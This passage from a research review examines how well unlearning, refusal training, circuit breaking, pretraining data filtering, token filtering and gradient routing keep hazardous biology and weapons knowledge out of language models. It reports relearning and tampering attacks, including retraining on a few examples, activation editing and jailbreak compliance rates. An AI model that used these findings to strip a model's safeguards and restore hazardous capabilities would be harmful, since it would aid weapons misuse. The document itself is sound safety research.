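To approximate this, they take a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four-fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. Suppose the magicians' guild had a developer make a model unlearn fifty unrelated tricks. If retraining on forty of them brings back the other ten, those ten must have been in the model all along, because the forty give no clue to them.

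Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with RMU and two other methods. One of these, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. The other trains it on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5% of its original level. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. The retraining used 628 questions and went through them at most six times. They measured the outcome as

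recovery rate = accuracy on held-out facts after unlearning and retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the knowledge was still there. The rate slightly overstates how much remained, because a model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 53%, which keeps 79% of the original model's margin over guessing.

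They also tried much stronger unlearning. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy to 25% on material the model should have kept, retraining brought the unwanted facts back. So the need to protect the rest of the model wasn't the only reason the methods failed. The facts also came back in a model whose makers had used a technique designed to resist fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with one set of facts, random birthdays for random names, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for wrong-answer training, but stayed high for RMU. Citing Jain and colleagues, they suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored superficially and are easier to remove. If so, tests that unlearn made-up facts taught this way will overstate how well unlearning works. This was one dataset, however,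 and they leave the question open.

The test can show that knowledge was hidden but can't prove that it's gone, because if a method hid each fact in a separate place, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. It also measures only separate facts, not skills such as writing code.

Other experiments recovered knowledge with even less training, or none. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. The researchers concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide what a model knows. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, the experimenter edited the activations of several unlearned models without training them further. Biology scores rose substantially for RMU. The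 edit also recovered 64% of the accuracy lost through negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. The experiment found no confirmed recovery for gradient difference, but retraining had undone that method in Deeb and Roger's test, so a method can pass one kind of test and fail another.

### Unlearning methods in 2026

The methods in Deeb and Roger's experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since designed new ones with relearning in mind. Some of the work tries to explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. According to the survey, NPO leaves a model in a sharp dip of the loss landscape, where a small change to the parameters is enough to undo the unlearning. A remedy is to train against the worst small change an attacker could make:

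minimise over the parameters: the maximum, over small changes to them, of the unlearning loss

The survey reports that NPO with this addition matches TAR, a compute-intensive method that simulates tampering during training. Matching TAR is not a strong result, because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. That was part of the reason O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison.

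*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (September 2026) traces the weakness to what it calls shallow alignment. It argues that unlearning mostly recruits parts of the network to suppress an answer and leaves the knowledge behind it in place, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues described. Its method therefore stops normally inactive neurons from becoming suppressors and protects the parameters that matter most for general knowledge. The paper reports that this method significantly outperforms the best earlier ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also aims to resist retraining, and it cites the 88% figure as evidence that current methods only hide knowledge.

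A developer releasing an open-weight model needs to know how much retraining a safeguard survives when attackers try many training settings. Beating earlier unlearning methods is weak evidence of this, because if those methods fail within several hundred steps, a new one could do far better and still fail within a thousand or two. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps, and a new unlearning method would need to hold up for about that long to be a real alternative.

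The way researchers check unlearning is also a problem. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests thirteen unlearning methods in models working as agents, notes that methods which change a model's parameters generally assume a question-and-answer test reveals whatever knowledge is left. Methods that intervene while the model is running, without changing its parameters, may block the answer but leave the knowledge in place. Like SafeBeam, these methods protect only models that the developer serves itself.

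### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether fine-tuning could remove knowledge even with a perfect target to aim for. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its Korean. As the target, they trained an "oracle" model of the same size on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the oracle's in both languages.

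After being trained to imitate the oracle, a model that had never seen Korean, the bilingual model behaved like it but hadn't forgotten Korean. When the team trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. The same thing happened with models that learned arithmetic and then had to lose multiplication and division. This extends the wrapper finding because it suggests that training on outputs can't be relied on to remove knowledge, even when the outputs are exactly right.

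The team also trained a model with fresh random parameters to copy the oracle's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Neither its initial parameters nor the oracle's outputs contained any knowledge of Korean.

A developer doesn't have an oracle, but can make a rough substitute by unlearning. Lee and colleagues applied RMU, gradient difference or MaxEnt to the bilingual model. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads unwanted text. They then distilled the result by training a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's predictions. The fresh model can train on unfiltered text, including Korean, because it learns from those predictions and not from the text itself. It learns nothing useful about Korean where the unlearned model's predictions aren't useful.

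The distilled models relearned much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the unlearning. On arithmetic, RMU did worse than MaxEnt. Before distillation, RMU had kept only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was meant to preserve, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

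Training a fresh model from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

damaged parameters = (1 − m) × unlearned parameters + m × random noise

The setting m runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which resets it completely. (The full formula also scales the noise.) Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then restores the useful abilities. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60% to 80% as much computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text. Models treated with two other methods designed to resist retraining, one of which trains against worst-case changes to the parameters, regained much more of the removed abilities after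 500 steps of relearning.

The evidence is thinner for weapons-related knowledge. The team used UNDO on a Google model of about 2 billion parameters, with m at only 0.25 and no noise, and tested it on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions under seven kinds of attack. Under every attack, the model relearned more slowly than with unlearning alone. But its MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining, and they expect a large developer to do better.

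They may be right, but nobody has shown it at that scale. The clearest successes are on models of 100 million parameters, and Korean is much easier to separate from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary virology. The relearning attacks also ran for only 500 steps. The idea is still attractive for companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since running unlearning first would add little to the cost.

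### What refusals are still good for

These weaknesses matter most when somebody is determined to get the knowledge out, and most people who ask a model something harmful will never retrain it. Zou and colleagues also measured how often models complied with simpler attempts. Llama 3 complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests and 8.3% of requests that used handwritten jailbreaks. The Mistral model, which was also trained to refuse, complied with 57.8% and 77.4% respectively. So refusals can stop most casual attempts, but only if the developer trains them well. These are 2024 models and the requests covered general harms, so the exact rates may not carry over to weapons questions put to current models.

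Refusals also take little training to add or repair. In Minder and colleagues' chemistry test, a small number of safety examples was enough to preserve them, and a developer that changes its mind about what the model should refuse can write new examples and train on them. With filtering, the developer has to pretrain again to remove more knowledge, or find the filtered texts and train on them to restore it. The flexibility of refusals is an advantage for a company that serves its model through an interface and can fix failures when it finds them.

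The two kinds of safeguard can also work together. When Zou and colleagues added refusals to the harmless text used in circuit breaking, the model became better at refusing harmful requests and kept more of its general ability.

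## Does filtering whole documents keep the knowledge out?

Refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking all start with a model that has already learned the unwanted facts, and they tend to leave those facts in place. Developers filter the training corpus in the hope that the model never learns them. Whether that works depends on how much of the unwanted material gets past the filter and how easily someone can teach the model the rest afterwards.

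O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of an attempt at filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same architecture and settings and differed only in their data, so a gap between two models' scores should come from the filtering, apart from random variation between training runs. They filtered for biology only.

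### A word list, then a classifier

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model pick out specialised terms from 15,231 of the 24,453 research papers that Li and colleagues had collected as WMDP's biology forget set, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They counted how often each term occurred in those papers and in papers on general biology, and kept it only if at least 40% of its occurrences came from the first group. This left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

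A keyword list for the Vanishing Lantern might include "silvered pane" and "lamp shutter". It would flag the handbooks, but also an architect's survey of an old theatre.

The list works by simple text search, so running it over hundreds of millions of documents takes very little compute, but it is crude. In a test on labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. The published sample of terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which helps explain the false alarms.

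The team therefore built a second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, to score each flagged document. The original papers were nearly all scientific articles, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam. So the team had a model rewrite papers as lectures and exams, and added web pages that the large Llama model had labelled. If the classifier gave any part of a document more than about a 1% chance of containing relevant content, the team removed the whole document.

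For both main filtered models, the team removed every pretraining document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. In midtraining, they again removed every flagged document for the "strong filter" model, which was 9.36% of the total. For the "weak filter" model, they kept the flagged midtraining documents that the classifier cleared and removed 4.96%. The filtered models went through their smaller corpora slightly more than once to keep the amount of training equal.

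Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation used for training, even when the team ran the classifier over both stages. About 70% of the added computation went on one-off preparation, such as writing and labelling examples for the classifier. A larger model needs more computation to train on each token, but filtering each token takes the same amount, so filtering's share should fall as models grow.

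O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how often the filter was wrong on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have taken a lot of work. They did print some of the midtraining documents that the weak filter removed. Many are biomedical papers, but others are a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about making software hard to copy, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate is probably high. In the EleutherAI post, they add that losing so much harmless text did little damage, which persuaded them that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

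### What the filtered models knew

The team measured biology knowledge with its two stricter versions of WMDP, the 868 shortcut-free questions and the set that scores each answer separately.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 shortcut-free questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
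| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

When the options were scored separately, the strong-filter model did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions from which the team had tried to remove shortcuts, both filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. Some biology may have got through the filters, or the models may have found clues in the options that the team missed.

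The team tested whether the filtered models scored badly only because the filter had also removed text that teaches a model to take multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after screening the examples with the word list. Both models gained about two points on the shortcut-free questions, so the gap of roughly ten points remained.

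Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak-filter model's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably noise, since what appears to be the same unfiltered model scores 47.08% in one of the paper's tables and 51.87% in another.

These benchmarks are less informative about subjects closely related to the removed one. The team tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. That is reasonable for showing that a filter is selective, but it means nobody measured the loss in the subjects where it was likely to be largest. RMU reduced one model's virology score to the level of random guessing, and a filter that removes thousands of virology papers could well do the same.

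The models were also weak, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions and spent the rest of their budget on more filtering experiments. Popular open models of similar size score much higher. On the shortcut-free questions, OLMo-2 7B scored 58.29% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64.63%. A model that learns more from each page might also reconstruct more of what the filter took out. None of the team's models were trained as chat assistants, so the results show which answer a model rates most likely, not how it would respond to a person who asked.

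### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, covering all four CBRN categories. Much of their post compares six classifiers for spotting harmful documents, from matching against a list of sensitive names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each document against written rules.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these on, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified the documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) It was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much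 smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

The ranking did not carry over to real data. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recheck the documents the small classifier flagged, the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on all the data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents. They decided to use the small classifier alone.

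Next they pretrained models in pairs, one on the full data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. They tried several filtering thresholds. At the one they highlight, the model trained on filtered data answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the model trained on the full data (±0.4 points each). They saw no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, code, prose or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

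The post's headline reports a 33% reduction, which is that 2.9-point drop corrected for chance. Without the scores, a reader might imagine a far larger drop. If ±0.4 is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. The 33% may also be slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues chose both the classifier and the threshold after looking at results on these same tests.

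### Comparing the two results

The same correction for chance can be applied to the scores from O'Brien and colleagues.

| Experiment | Questions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Reduction, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | Shortcut-free biology | 43.20% | 34.68% | 8.5 | 47% |
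| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | Shortcut-free biology | 43.20% | 33.87% | 9.3 | 51% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | All biology | 52.79% | 39.91% | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | All biology | 52.79% | 41.16% | 11.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | Options scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 11.9 | 105% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | Options scored separately | 36.34% | 26.77% | 9.6 | 84% |

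The measured reduction for the same two models ranges from 42% to 105% depending on how the questions are asked, and which filter does better also changes. (A figure above 100% means the model scored slightly below guessing.) Because the results vary this much within one experiment, 51% for the word list and 33% for Anthropic's classifier do not show that the word list works better.

The models also differed too much for a fair comparison. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, barely above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. Always picking the longest answer scores well above that on the biology questions. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report dropping the questions that can be answered from the options alone.

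The filters also had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and they built their word list from the papers the exam was based on. Few developers would have such a close match between filter and test. Chen and colleagues looked for harmful content in four categories, and when they read samples of what their classifier had flagged, they found what they meant to remove. Their filter may have been more precise and left in more of the neighbouring science, which WMDP also tests. That is a guess, but a more precise filter would produce a smaller reduction without being worse. WMDP also has no nuclear or radiological questions, so the 33% doesn't measure the effect on half of the categories Anthropic set out to filter.

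### Retraining the filtered models

Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, and they leave this to future work. O'Brien and colleagues, who had open-weight models in mind, made this their main question.

The researchers gave the attacker very good data, retraining each model on the WMDP forget set, which contains the papers that the exam questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They found ten earlier studies that had tried to restore this kind of biology knowledge in models of at least a billion parameters. The longest attack in those studies ran for 3,000 steps, and most were far shorter.

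All the models improved with retraining, but the filtered ones still ended noticeably behind the unfiltered one. The model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little retraining. From these results, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering outperforms the best post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

The team also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which contained nothing aimed at biological risk. Even then, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, whereas the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. Someone with no relevant documents can therefore undo circuit breaking, but can't give a filtered model knowledge it never had.

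Filtering did less well against attacks that don't change the model's parameters. Circuit breaking resisted better than filtering when the team showed the models 16 example questions with answers before the real one. Directly manipulating the filtered models' internal activity also raised their multiple-choice scores, which surprised the team. The same manipulation failed when the options were scored separately, so the team suspects it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the best protection across these attacks. Neither method, nor the two combined, stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

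The team tried to improve on filtering by mixing false biology documents into midtraining, with no clear benefit. Their result also does not extend to harm in general. When they retrained the filtered models of Maini and colleagues, those models were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered versions.

### Is 10,000 steps enough?

The filtered models did learn from retraining, so the paper's results are weaker than Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, claimed in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the study. He said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the EleutherAI post, the team deliberately uses the term tamper resistance rather than tamper robustness. They don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited retraining on good data, but hope it will be enough against people who have little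 data.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 retraining steps isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands, but may lack the right text to train on. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that a good retraining set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. Real weapons knowledge should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy for it. But they admit that nobody understands well how a dataset's effectiveness relates to the effort put into making it.

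In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full retraining run of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 10 hours on a single high-end GPU and costs about $50. The model's original training took over 15,000 GPU-hours. They also describe the result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues do, saying the filter's effect takes up to 10,000 steps to reverse. The two accounts may differ because retraining also improves the unfiltered model, so a filtered model can reach the unfiltered model's original performance and still trail its performance after retraining.

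So nearly all of the protection comes from the scarcity of data, and how scarce the data is varies between subjects. The WMDP forget set consists of published papers that took expertise to choose, but once someone has published such a list, later attackers can use it without that expertise. Information that governments keep secret is harder to get, but a web corpus is unlikely to contain much of it anyway.

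Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the removed data is easy to get. They worked with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences the way ordinary language models learn from text. Developers often release these models openly and have already begun to leave viral proteins out of the training data. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and this loss grew with model size, while performance on other proteins was almost unchanged. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model had gained only 36% as much from scaling up as the unfiltered model on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral ones.

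Then they retrained the filtered models on the removed sequences, and nearly all of the lost ability came back. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost between $47 and $79. Larger models took more computing to recover, so the cost might become significant for a much bigger one, but at these sizes it wouldn't deter anyone. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that attackers may be able to recover filtered abilities in biological models, either by fine-tuning or by probing, which means training a simple predictor on a model's internal activity. If probing works, the filtered model already had part of the ability, presumably because it had learned it from related sequences that the filter kept.

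Protein models are very different from chatbots, and the ability to predict how proteins behave may transfer between protein families more readily than facts transfer between documents. But filtering can also look fragile in language models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained language models of up to about a billion parameters after removing the most medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. It then measured how much medical text a model had to train on to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With filtering alone, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, around 0.0005% of the text it had already trained on. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 0.055%, a proportion over a hundred times larger.

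Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, long before it has learned enough facts to pass an exam. Glarou and Jaggi also chose whichever training settings worked fastest against each model. Medicine is also a broad subject, and plenty of it must remain in a web corpus after the most medical documents are removed. For weapons, the exam is the closer measure, since a person who wants help needs correct facts more than a convincing style. Neither test measures whether the model can help with a long practical task.

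## What is gained by acting on single tokens or on the weights during pretraining?

A document filter can only keep or drop a whole page, so it either loses the page's harmless paragraphs or lets through any hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens instead. Other teams let the model train on the hazardous text but steer what it learns from it into weights that the developer can delete.

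### Medicine scattered through ordinary pages

Models can learn about a subject from scattered fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English pages that occasionally quoted a line of French, and it could still produce some basic French.

Rathi and Radford found medical text scattered in much the same way through FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical. Filtering out the flagged documents would therefore remove about as much non-medical text as medical text, and more than half of all documents would stay in the corpus and still contain some medical tokens.

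Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because the models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable skill in dangerous subjects. The models were meant to keep their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. "Medicine" covered anything useful in a clinic, including diagnoses, drugs, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or animal behaviour.

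Researchers have tried two ways of filtering tokens. Suppose one sentence of a theatre memoir reveals how the Vanishing Lantern trick works. With loss masking, the model still reads the sentence, but training ignores how well the model predicted it, so the model gets no practice at producing it. Removal also replaces each token of the sentence with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps the page coherent, but the model may still learn something about the trick, because understanding that sentence helps it predict the harmless ones that follow. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

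### Labelling the tokens

Labelled documents are easy to find, but no large set of labelled medical tokens existed. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used an existing autoencoder for a 9-billion-parameter Google model. One Claude model described each feature in words, another picked out the medical descriptions, and the team discarded unreliable features, leaving 600.

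The team labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, four standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that drew some response from at least one feature, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where a word list might catch only "catheter".

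Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It is built on two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words on both sides. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.941 for the equivalent document classifier, so the advantage of token filtering doesn't come from more accurate labels.

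A developer might not find suitable features for a weapons subject, so Rathi and Radford tried coarser labels. A Claude model judged whole sentences or documents, and each token got the label of the sentence or document it was in. Classifiers trained on these labels were slightly worse filters, and the gap widened as models grew, but they still worked.

### What a compute slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured medical ability mainly by loss, a number that is high when a model predicts text badly. To make the losses easier to interpret, they asked how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

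compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The token-filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Putting the knowledge back took far less effort than one would expect from the slowdown.

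Model sizes give a rougher but more intuitive comparison. Larger models in this study also trained on proportionally more text, so computing grew roughly with the square of model size. By this measure, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model of 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one of 22 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, which suggests that the 7,000 figure relies on extending a trend line past the data and is less reliable than the finding of a large gap between the two methods.

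Both slowdowns grew with model size. Unfiltered models got better at medicine as they grew, and filtered ones improved more slowly.

To check that the effect wasn't confined to predicting text, the team trained its largest models to answer multiple-choice questions. On two medical exams, one drawn from Indian entrance tests and the other from United States licensing questions, both the document-filtered and token-filtered models scored around chance. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on MMLU's medical questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

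In a separate comparison using models with 521 million parameters, the team varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When the filters reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering consistently reduced performance on biology less.

The largest models also answered common health questions in their own words, and another model graded the answers. Token filtering made correct answers between 10 and 20 times less frequent (the paper's text and a chart caption give different figures). When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model said that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Models trained with token filtering could still learn to refuse medical questions.

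### Retraining the token-filtered models

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they picked the learning rate that reached that level fastest. They included RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, as a comparison.

At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Before the attack, RMU looked by far the strongest, with a loss on medical text three times that of token removal. It lost most of that lead within a couple of training steps.

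The 1.5 is disappointing for document filtering, which did far better than post-training safeguards in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Part of the reason is probably that those experiments scored exam answers, not the prediction of medical papers.

The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training tokens to recover, whichever method had protected them, but the share fell faster for RMU. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, by contrast, larger models needed a larger share. The two results may not conflict, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, which makes any fixed amount of retraining a smaller share.

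### When the labels are wrong

Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped even a small share of their classifier's labels. Starting to filter 40% of the way through pretraining also made it around ten times less effective than filtering from the start, so developers need to clean the early data too.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove far too much text. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. The model does perform somewhat worse on all subjects. Rathi and Radford also warn that the favourable trend with model size could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

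The classifier that labels their tokens detects text *about* medicine. Some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine, and the classifier would miss it.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

If mislabelled text is the main weakness of filtering, one answer is to let the model's own learning sort out the text that the labels miss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this. In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on both the text and the weight. In simplified form:

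change to a weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

The gradient gives the direction to move the weight to predict the text better. A mask of 1 lets the text change the weight as usual, and a mask of 0 blocks the change. The developer sets the masks so that text on the unwanted subject changes only a reserved group of weights, and deletes that group after training.

The idea is useful only if it works with imperfect labels, because a developer with perfect ones could simply filter the data. Its appeal rests on what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which related text seems to strengthen a part of the network that already specialises in a subject. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the word "California" to one reserved dimension of its internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that dimension also included "Oregon",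 "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed.

Gradient routing was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of those stories were labeled, routing their training updates to reserved neurons and then deleting those neurons removed more than filtering the labeled stories out of the training data.

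Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer, and treat each piece of text in one of three ways:

| Text | While the model reads it | What the model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
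| Uncertain or unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

Zeroing the reserved weights on harmless text trains the model to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets them to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using a real, imperfect classifier. They compared it with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, their model knew less biology than either filtered model, but reaching that level took about 6% more computation.

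When the models were retrained, however, restoring biology to the unfiltered model's level took 92 million tokens for localisation, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for RMU. Localisation therefore took about seven times as many tokens to undo as unlearning, but was no harder to undo than filtering. Its advantage over filtering is that it separates biology more cleanly from neighbouring subjects when some labels are wrong. In much smaller models, from 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the ordinary weights as size increased. This is encouraging, but these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

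### One training run, several models

A single pretraining run can provide both a model with the knowledge and, once the reserved weights are deleted, a model without it. Filtering the corpus produces only the model without it, so a company that also wants an unrestricted model for vetted users would have to pretrain twice. With several sensitive subjects, filtering multiplies the number of training runs.

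Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a method called GRAM for this purpose. Each layer of the network has its usual large block of neurons, the core, plus one small module per sensitive subject. The layer's output is a sum in which switches turn modules on or off:

output = core(input) + s₁ × module₁(input) + s₂ × module₂(input) + …

Each switch s is 1 or 0. When the model trains on text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module both process it. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is occasionally switched on so that the core learns to work with a module active.

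The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced a model that can be served with any of the 16 combinations of its four modules. On general text and on both kept and removed subjects, GRAM used a fifth of the training compute to perform about the same as five separate models, one trained on general text alone and four with one subject added. It also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, although the test deliberately limited the attacker to about half a million tokens.

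Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training compute that would reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 matches an ordinary model, and 0 would be perfect removal. Their ratios for removed subjects imply much smaller slowdowns than 7,000-fold. In a preliminary test on children's stories, a topic the model was supposed to lack scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, equivalent to a slowdown of less than twofold. A model that has read thousands of other stories can predict a story on a missing topic fairly well, so this result reflects the test as much as the method. It also shows how much a headline figure depends on how far the removed subject differs from the rest of the corpus.

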